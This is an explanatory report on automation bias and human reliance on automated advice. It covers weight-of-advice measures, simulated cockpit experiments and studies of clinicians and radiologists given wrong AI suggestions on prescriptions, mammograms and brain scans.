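# How automated advice changes human judgement: automation bias, order effects, decision fatigue and expertise

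## How reliance on advice is measured

Automated advice is a recommendation, prediction or warning that a machine gives to a person who then makes the decision. For example, a prescribing program may flag a drug interaction, a cockpit display may report an engine fire, a risk-scoring tool may recommend that a judge refuse bail, or a chatbot may propose a diagnosis. The person can accept the advice, reject it, or move part of the way towards it. Psychologists began to study this choice in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers have since studied it in hospitals, courts, public offices and software firms. The choice matters because many organisations that use a machine's output leave a human in charge, assuming that the human will catch the machine's mistakes. How often people catch them depends on how good the tool is, when its advice appears, how much the person knows, and perhaps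 how hurried or tired they are.

### The terms

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking for oneself, and so to repeat its errors. For example, a driver might follow the satnav past three signs saying the road is closed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard definition from cockpit research, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental short cut).

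Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, which the psychologist Linda Skitka studied for NASA. In *Automation*, Skitka describes a commission error as acting on a wrong automated recommendation, as when a doctor withholds a safe medicine because an alert wrongly marks it as dangerous. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly and no alert appears. These errors are easier to count than to explain. The definition of automation bias includes a cause, a lack of checking, but Lyell and colleagues point to experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

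In a negative consultation, a person changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after seeing the advice. For example, a general practitioner picks the right antibiotic, then switches after reading the software's wrong suggestion. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review centred on healthcare, proposed using the rate of these switches to measure the bias. The advantage of this measure is that the first answer is on record, so ignorance alone cannot explain the error.

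Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A loan officer over-relies by approving a bad loan because the software recommended it, and under-relies by turning down a good loan that the software recommended.

Anchoring is the tendency for a value seen early to pull a later judgement towards it. For example, a valuer who has seen a high asking price tends to value the house more highly than one who has seen a low price. With automated advice, the anchor can be the machine's number or the person's own first guess, so the order matters. An AI-first workflow shows the advice together with the case, while a human-first workflow shows it only after the person has recorded a judgement.

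Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm and not a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more weight for that reason. Health Education England describes an experienced clinician who prefers tried methods and dismisses an AI system's predictions despite strong evidence that it performs well. This is aversion only if the clinician would have given the same predictions more weight coming from a person. A forecaster who moves further towards a number labelled "computer model" than towards the same number labelled "colleague" shows appreciation. A test therefore has to present identical advice under two labels, as the experiments with forecasters and officer cadets later in this report do.

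### Weight of advice

Much of this research uses a set-up that psychologists developed for advice between people. A "judge" gives a first answer, an "advisor" offers a recommendation, and the judge gives a final answer; *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how studies of AI took it over, with the machine as advisor. Where the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far the judge moved:

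$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 40 coats, a forecasting program predicts 60, and the manager settles on 50. The manager has moved 10 coats across a 20-coat gap between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A manager who stays at 40 has a weight of 0, and one who adopts 60 has a weight of 1. A manager who lowers the estimate to 30 in response to the program has a weight of −0.5, and one who goes above 60 has a weight greater than 1.

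Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that a weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable for well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate. They cite an average of about 0.3 in research on advice-taking, and about 0.54 for general practitioners who received an AI system's estimates of cancer risk. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) offers a way to interpret such figures. If people weight each source by how precise they believe it to be, a weight *w* implies that they take the advice to be *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as their own estimate. A weight of 0.5 then implies that they consider the two equally precise, and a weight of 0.3 that they consider the advice less than half as precise. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good the advice was, which the formula does not include.

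A positive weight on advice is weak evidence of anchoring. In their experiment on tumour-cell estimates, Rosbach and colleagues treat a systematic shift towards the AI system's number as an anchoring effect. But a person who moves halfway towards that number because it is informative has the same weight, 0.5, as a person who moves halfway because of anchoring.

The measure fails when the advice equals the first estimate. If the program also predicts 40 coats, the denominator is zero, and a manager who stays at 40 may trust the program completely or may never have looked at it. When the advice is close to the first estimate, small changes can produce extreme values. With advice of 41, a final estimate of 43 gives a weight of 3 and a final estimate of 38 gives −2, though the manager has moved by only two or three coats. Many researchers set every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to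 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the real size of the effect. They instead divide the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance left to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the move. The manager who retreated from 40 to 30 scores 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25, and looks like someone who mildly accepted the advice.

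### Why following advice is not in itself a bias

Many decisions are yes or no, and for these the question is how many wrong answers the advice corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. Suppose a person who is right in 80 of 100 cases always follows a tool that is right in 90. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the tool is no more likely to fail on the cases the person gets wrong.

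| Person alone | Tool | Cases | Result of following the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | Still right |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | Repaired |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Spoiled |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Still wrong |

The total rises from 80 to 90 (80 + 18 − 8), although the person accepts all ten of the tool's errors. Eight of these are negative consultations, and each would count as automation bias in a study that measured only errors. Yet following the tool every time is the best policy for someone who cannot tell which cases it gets wrong. A person who could tell would reach 98.

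Now suppose an experimenter presents only the ten cases with wrong advice. The person gets eight of them right alone but none with the tool, so accuracy falls from 80% to zero. This correctly measures the harm wrong advice does when it occurs, but not the tool's net effect, because it leaves out the 18 cases in which correct advice fixes the person's mistakes. Adding cases with correct advice helps only if the tool is wrong about as often as it would be in practice. If the experimenter makes the tool wrong in 30 cases of 100, a person who always follows it gets 70 right, ten fewer than they would alone. For similar reasons, the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures from a mammogram experiment to practice. The simulated tool in that experiment gave wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 test cases.

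In this example, whether the errors are independent affects only how much a human check could add. Always following the tool gives 90 correct answers however much the errors overlap. If the tool's ten errors all fell among the person's own twenty, following the tool would correct ten of the person's errors and introduce none, and even a person who always chose correctly between the two answers would get only 90 right.

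The example also shows how much a reported rate depends on the denominator. The eight negative consultations are 8% of all cases, 31% of the 26 cases in which person and tool disagreed, and 100% of the cases in which the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Definitions of over-reliance also differ. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half counted every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, which would be ten cases here. Most of the others excluded cases in which the person was wrong from the start, which would leave eight. The narrower count is more logical because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, reliance can't be inferred from a case in which the first decision and the advice agree.

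Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, asked 26 British general practitioners to prescribe for 20 simulated patients each, before and after they saw computer advice that was right 70% of the time. Their accuracy over the 520 cases rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, the net result of advice that improved 13.1% of the decisions and worsened 5.2%. Goddard also describes an earlier experiment by Friedman and colleagues with two diagnostic programs, in which the advice led doctors to add the correct diagnosis to their lists in 12% of cases and to remove it in 6%.

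Goddard's doctors changed some correct decisions to wrong ones after seeing the computer's advice, which suggests they relied on it too much, but a doctor who had copied the advice every time would have scored 70%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, identify this contradiction in the usual practice of counting each time someone accepts wrong advice as over-reliance. A team that does better than the human alone but worse than the machine alone has apparently relied on the advice too little, yet this practice would label its accepted errors as over-reliance.

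Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the machine's answer when the two disagree, and compare it with the probability for an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They distinguish the loss caused by following the machine too often or too seldom from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. The second loss can be very large. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the extreme values for a tool that is right in 66.7% of cases and a person who follows it in 66.7%. The person's accuracy is 100% if they override only wrong recommendations, and 33.3% if they override only correct ones. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with questions from the American law-school entrance test, they found that participants had followed the AI system more than was ideal, but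 that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the system on the wrong questions.

Goddard's figures fit that pattern. She assigned right and wrong advice at random, so roughly 35% of the cases should have paired a wrong first answer with right advice, and 15% a right first answer with wrong advice. By that estimate, the doctors corrected a little over a third of the wrong answers that came with right advice and abandoned about a third of the right answers that came with wrong advice, which is hardly better than changing their answers at random.

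### What each design can show

The most direct way to find the net effect of advice is to compare people who have it with people who don't. In Skitka's study, students with a monitoring aid missed far more of the events it failed to flag than students without one did, but they responded correctly to more events overall. Either result alone would be misleading. The comparison is less reliable if the tool's error rate is unrealistic, and because it yields group averages, it cannot identify which decisions the advice changed.

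A researcher has to vary whether advice is correct to separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice. Lyell and colleagues did this and also included a condition without advice. They gave 120 medical students nine scenarios in a simulated prescribing system, each containing one dangerous prescription. Three scenarios had no alerts, three had an alert that flagged the dangerous drug, and three had an alert that flagged a safe drug and missed the dangerous one. The students had a drug reference at hand, and the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check.

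| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous prescription (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students missed 77.8% of the dangerous prescriptions when the alerts were wrong, but they missed almost half without any alerts, so the wrong alerts account for about 29 percentage points. The table also gives a rough estimate of how reliable the alerts must be. If both kinds of error count equally, the alerts have to be right in about two out of three scenarios before they prevent more errors than they cause. This assumes that students would treat a more reliable system in the same way, which is doubtful.

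A before-and-after design, like Goddard's, records what each person thought before seeing the advice, so it shows individual changes of mind. The results can also be split by whether the advice was correct. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a gain of 13.4 percentage points where the AI system was right and a loss of 4.8 where it was wrong. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a first decision. This is somewhat artificial, because having to commit to an answer may change how people treat the advice, and in many workplaces the advice is on the screen from the start. Some researchers add a further distortion to save time. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants saw advice only when it contradicted their first yes-or-no decision. They learned this, so they knew the machine disagreed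 as soon as any advice appeared. In the same review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or paid online workers, who may behave differently from radiologists or judges.

Field data come from real work, so they show how often professionals override a tool when it has its natural error rate and the consequences are real. *Black Box Warning* cites research on automated readings of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. Researchers can measure this only if someone later establishes the right answer. Override rates alone are much harder to interpret, because the records seldom show what the professional would have decided without the tool. If a person and a tool are each right in 95% of yes-or-no cases and err independently,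 they agree in 90.5% of them, so about nine in ten of the tool's recommendations would be recorded as accepted even if the person never read them.

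## Pilots and students in simulated cockpits

Research on automation bias began with jobs in which a person watches a machine. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People are poorly suited to this. Their attention to a display on which little happens declines within about half an hour, and without practice they lose the skills they need most when the automation fails. They also struggle to check a computer that works faster than they do or weighs more factors, and often can judge only whether its output looks acceptable.

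In 1992 Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani reported an experiment with professional crews in a full flight simulator. When an engine problem arose, an electronic checklist recommended shutting down one engine, although the gauges showed that the other was in worse condition. Three-quarters of the crews with that checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of the crews with a paper checklist, though the groups were small. Mosier, Linda Skitka, Mark Burdick and others then ran a series of larger experiments and called the phenomenon automation bias.

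### Students with and without an aid

Skitka tested whether an aid causes people to miss things they would otherwise notice by having 80 undergraduates complete eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned with a symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map and another when a gauge entered its red zone.

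Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Of 100 events, it handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six, for example by reporting that a normal gauge was in the red zone. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so students could catch any error by glancing at the right part of the screen.

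| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with aid | Average correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 (implied by the totals) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said that the gap in performance should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

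Yet the aid helped overall. Compared with students who didn't have it, those who did handled about 11 more events correctly when it was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. Each failure cancelled the benefit of about four correct announcements. At that rate, the aid would do more harm than good only if it failed on more than about one event in five. This assumes that students would rely on a worse aid just as much, and that all events matter equally, which they do not in a real cockpit.

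The students did not think the aid was infallible. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. The aid did not help them track more accurately than the students without one, and they found the experiment just as difficult.

### Professional pilots

Students with a few minutes of practice and nothing at stake may behave differently from professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, therefore tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator with computerised displays. The automation sometimes failed to carry out a command correctly, such as loading a new altitude, and the pilots missed about 55% of these failures. More experienced pilots were, if anything, more susceptible to omission errors.

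The pilots also saw a false engine fire message while the other engine indicators were normal. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down. When they later described their decisions, pilots tended to remember other expected signs of trouble that had not been there.

These results are harder to interpret than those from the students. No pilots flew without the automation, so the study cannot show how many of the failures they would have missed anyway. The fire message was also a single event, and pilots have good reason to obey it. An airliner can fly on one engine, but an unchecked fire may destroy it, so shutting down a healthy engine may be a safer mistake than ignoring a real fire. The false memories are stronger evidence of a bias, because caution alone would not lead a pilot to recall signs that never appeared.

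### Accountability, a second person and training

One way the researchers tried to reduce the errors was to hold people accountable for their performance. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of hiring decisions, cites flight simulations that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran with students. Automation bias fell when the students were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Imposing accountability made no significant difference with the 25 pilots, but the sample was small, and professional pilots may already expect to answer for their flying.

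*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that both students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful people may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check.

Later experiments also gave mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, people checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly when they were told that it could make errors, but not when they were told that they were responsible for the decision.

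Skitka tested whether a second crew member reduces errors by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in the same simulated cockpit. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped to monitor the instruments. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone. However, the "co-pilots" also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties, so the experiment doesn't show what an observer with nothing else to do would catch. Professional two-person crews also made both kinds of error, but the study of them had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

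The same student experiment compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second learned that they had to. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

| Training | Average wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
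| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference. It cut commission errors by about a third compared with the basic training, though students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. It had no effect on omission errors, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in the published version of the study. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen reduced neither kind of error.

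The difference between the two kinds of error makes practical sense. When the aid gives a wrong instruction, a trained person has something specific to check and knows when to check it. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts a check, so the person has to keep watching all the instruments for the whole flight.

### Why people follow the aid

The standard explanation is that pilots use the aid as a short cut. Without it, a pilot who suspects a fault reads and compares several instruments to work out what is wrong. An automated message gives an answer before this search begins. Because the message is usually right, acting on it saves effort and rarely causes trouble, so the pilot stops looking elsewhere. Pilots may also skip the search when there is no warning, if they assume this means nothing is wrong.

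This explanation leaves open whether people fail to look at the other instruments or look at them and give them too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities by removing the need to look. In one written scenario, a computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Seventy students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. Overall, the students did not prefer the computer, and when one source was more reliable they usually followed it. There was also no general preference for the computer in two further scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people do not look.

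In the car and reactor scenarios, when one source recommended acting and the other implied that nothing was wrong, students tended to choose action, whichever source recommended it. The tendency was strongest in the reactor scenario when failing to act could release radiation. In the simulated cockpit, the aid's wrong instructions generally told students to do something. Some of their commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for action rather than for automation.

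Diffusion of responsibility is another possible cause. People often put in less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which members of three-person groups thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as people working alone. Someone who treats the aid as a colleague in charge of monitoring may monitor less themselves. In the student experiment, those who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than what caused it.

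The third explanation is complacency, meaning that people monitor a usually reliable system too little. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 by giving people two manual tasks to do while an automated system checked for engine faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four-fifths. People whose only task was to watch the engine display caught nearly all of them. This suggests that complacency arises partly because people have limited attention and direct it away from the task that seems not to need it.

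Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed fault does not prove complacency, because even an ideal monitor would check a reliable system only occasionally and would sometimes miss a failure. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than they should have, given how often the system fails and how serious a failure would be. Skitka's experiment compared students with and without an aid, but it did not measure how often they looked at the gauges or establish how often they should have.

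Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought these ideas together in a 2010 review, "Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation". They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. In their account, how much attention a person gives the system depends on their attitudes, their workload and the system's reliability. Each time the person skips a check and nothing goes wrong, they learn that checking is unnecessary, and they check less. They found both problems in experts as well as novices and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is consistent with Skitka's training result, in which students who learned about the errors made fewer of them but still made many.

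Manzey's own experiments tested this more directly, because they recorded which information people opened before acting. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey, 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked less of the relevant information. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, though still not everything they needed to. Similarly, medical students in a prescribing simulator who spent less of their time viewing drug references made more errors of both kinds.

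However, some participants in this line of research opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis, so failure to search cannot explain their errors. Parasuraman and Manzey suggested that people may discount evidence that contradicts the aid, or may look at that evidence without taking it in, as a driver can look towards a cyclist and fail to notice them. The pilots' false memories of the engine fire fit either explanation, though pilots who never looked might also have filled in the missing signs later.

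Skitka's scenarios do not rule this out. The text told students what the gauges showed, and the experimenters checked that they understood the conflict before asking for a decision. People working with real instruments have to notice and interpret the conflict themselves, often while doing something else. Many commission errors therefore probably happen because people do not look for contradictory evidence, but making them open it would not prevent all of these errors.

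### From cockpits to clinics

Hospitals adopted computer programs that suggested diagnoses, interpreted test results and warned about prescriptions, and medical researchers began to ask whether doctors made the same errors as pilots. Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies from healthcare and other fields. By pooling the few that allowed a comparison, they estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). This is a relative increase, so if 40% of doctors would get a case wrong on their own, about 50% would get it wrong after bad advice.

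The review also reported that clinicians abandoned a correct decision for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. These negative consultations are counted as a share of all cases in a study, so the chance that a given piece of wrong advice will overturn a correct judgement is higher.

The medical figures are far smaller than those from the cockpit, and much of the difference comes from how well people do without help. In the cockpit, students with no aid missed only 3% of the critical events, so a rise to 41% multiplied their risk almost 14-fold. The medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues already missed almost half of the dangerous prescriptions without alerts, so their risk would have little more than doubled even if wrong alerts had made them miss every one.

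*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in healthcare. It found automation bias in people who had a single task, contrary to the view that the bias arises only during multitasking. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis, and the advice was hard to check. Lyell and Coiera proposed that the mental effort of checking matters more than the number of tasks. They also warned that studies reported the bias in very different ways and that few tested whether errors were significantly more common than in a control group.

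The prescribing experiment only partly supported this proposal. Lyell and colleagues interrupted the students in some scenarios and made others more complex, and neither change affected automation bias. The result for interruptions suggests that automation bias does not require competing tasks. But if mental effort were the main cause, the more complex scenarios should have produced more bias, though perhaps they were not difficult enough to do so.

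The error rates from the 1990s were measured with simple aids that researchers had programmed to fail at set moments, and they cannot predict how often people follow the errors of a current AI system. Later trials have tested radiologists with AI suggestions and physicians with chatbots. These newer systems also fail differently. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) points out that a machine-learning system may be reliable on familiar cases but wrong with high confidence on a kind of case missing from its training data, and a busy clinician has little reason to suspect the error. Chatbots may add to the problem because they write fluently whether or not they are right, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study directly testing whether this increases automation bias.

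Current systems can also be much harder to check. The students in Skitka's experiment had gauges that were always accurate, so they could spot an error at a glance. A doctor who doubts a chatbot's diagnosis may have to work through the patient's history and test results again.

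## Radiologists given wrong mammogram suggestions

Mammograms (breast X-rays) are hard to read. A small cancer can look like ordinary dense tissue, and trained readers often disagree about the same image. A radiologist who doubts an AI system's suggestion can check it only by interpreting the image again.

Many radiologists report mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS (the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). Its main categories run from 1 to 5, and each has a usual next step.

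| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing abnormal | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Another scan, often after six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy |
| 5 | Very likely cancer | Biopsy |

An error of one category can be trivial or serious. A woman whose mammogram belongs in category 5 will still have a biopsy if the radiologist chooses 4, but a woman whose mammogram belongs in category 4 may wait six months if the radiologist chooses 3.

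### Twelve planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 |
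|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, better than the two less experienced groups and about the same as the most experienced one. All three groups rejected roughly a fifth of the correct suggestions. The very experienced radiologists did better because they corrected almost half of the wrong ones, while the inexperienced radiologists corrected only a fifth. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies.

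The inexperienced radiologists scored 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with correct ones, but the wrong suggestions probably lowered their scores by less than that. Nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, and these radiologists would probably have scored below 79.7% without the help of correct ones.

The tool's first ten answers also made it look far more accurate than it was. A tool that is right 70% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time, so some of the radiologists' reliance on it was a reasonable response to misleading evidence.

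### A commercial tool's own errors

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a July 2026 news report from AuntMinnie, describes an experiment at the University of Nottingham that used a commercial tool. According to *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, the ten participants worked in the British breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read a set of mammograms unaided, then read it again with the tool six weeks later. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed.

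The tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. For those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. This is better evidence of omission errors than the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues provides, because the tool's errors were real and the same people had read the same images unaided. The result shows what happens when the tool misses a cancer, but not how often it misses one in practice.

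The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 normal mammograms that it wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. That share should have fallen if readers had simply believed the marks. One possible reason is that a low suspicion score reassured readers who were already worried about an area. The tool gave each mark a score and displayed marks that scored as low as 10 out of 100. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the tool. The tool placed three marks on it, with scores from 10 to 35, and only two readers marked something for recall when they used it.

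Eye-tracking cameras showed that when the tool had missed a cancer, readers fixated slightly less often than without it (0.44 times a second against 0.47) and for slightly less time. In an earlier experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support looked more at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. Looking this way could help when the tool marks the right place but do harm when the cancer is somewhere else. However, the changes in gaze at Nottingham seem too small to explain a loss of 32 percentage points. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark, much as some participants in the process-control experiments read the right information and still followed a false diagnosis.

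The proportion of cancers in a test also affects how radiologists read mammograms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three breast radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Two of the three read each mammogram, first without a commercial AI system and six weeks later with it.

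| Who read the mammograms | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in routine screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI system alone | 69% | 96% |

The study radiologists recalled far more women than the original radiologists had, perhaps because they gradually noticed how common cancer was in the set. With the AI system, their rates of finding cancer and of wrongly recalling healthy women both moved towards the system's own. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, but they wrongly recalled 71 fewer healthy women. They were more likely to abandon a correct suspicion when the signs of cancer were subtle. These numbers do not apply to routine screening, where radiologists recall few healthy women, so the system has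 fewer false recalls to prevent.

### False alarms on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, studied false alarms for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without commercial software, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans contained a false alarm that the software had produced in ordinary use. The researchers first showed the readers five correct examples to build trust, and told them to look at the software's marks before the original scan. (The order in which people see advice can itself affect their judgement.)

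Each group had three readers, who gave 30 judgements in total on the places where the software raised a false alarm.

| Readers | Rated "certainly no aneurysm": without AI → with AI | Recommended a follow-up MRI scan: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 |

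The false alarms clearly influenced the trainees, but the software also helped them. They found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. The neuroradiologists found 94% without AI, so they had little to gain. The selected scans had either false alarms or correct marks, so the experiment does not show what trainees would do when the software misses an aneurysm. The neuroradiologists' resistance to false alarms is also less certain than it appears in the table, because the result comes from only three people.

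A radiologist may also act on a false alarm without believing it. Two of the nine said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm.

### The right category and the wrong plan

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) measured diagnosis and action separately in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training as radiologists) written reports on 15 fictional patients. Each report included an AI estimate of breast cancer risk, which either agreed with experts' judgement or was deliberately wrong. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and then a plan, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

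Residents in their first three years chose the right plan in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. For patients with cancer, the figures were 92% and 48%. More advanced residents, who had all completed a placement in breast radiology, did about as well either way (90.7% and 89.3%).

When the estimate was wrong, the residents still chose the right category 93 times. In 18 of those cases (19.4%), they chose the plan that matched the wrong estimate. For example, a resident might recognise a lump as benign but order a biopsy because the AI reported a high risk. The reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3%. An experiment that records only the diagnosis would miss these errors, even though the plan determines what happens to the patient.

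Dusunceli Atman and colleagues interpret this as residents changing their plan to follow the AI, but no resident saw the same case with both estimates, so the experiment did not record individual changes of mind. Some residents would have chosen an unsuitable plan anyway, since early-stage residents did so in almost a quarter of cases even when the estimate was correct. Their accuracy in choosing the category also fell, from 57.3% when the estimate was correct to 38.7% when it was wrong.

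Oddly, residents in their fourth and fifth years resisted wrong advice almost completely, while very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment rated fewer than half of the cases correctly after a wrong suggestion. This is probably because the residents read descriptions instead of images. The findings were already written out in the report, so someone who knew the rules could check the AI's estimate against them. Similarly, in Skitka's written scenarios, students who read what the gauges showed did not generally prefer the computer.

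Trainees can also benefit from a real tool. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten residents to reassess 112 consecutive breast examinations with a commercial AI system. The residents could see their own earlier ratings and changed the BI-RADS category in only 9.7% of readings. When experts had placed a case in category 4 or 5, the residents did the same 72.0% of the time without the system and 82.3% of the time with it. The residents did not reread the examinations without AI for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images again.

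### Experience and chest X-rays

These experiments suggest that AI affects inexperienced radiologists most, but a much larger experiment on chest X-rays seems to contradict them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess patients with and without an AI system's predictions. The radiologists gave a probability for each possible finding, and the researchers compared their answers with the combined opinion of five chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but on average its predictions did not improve their accuracy.

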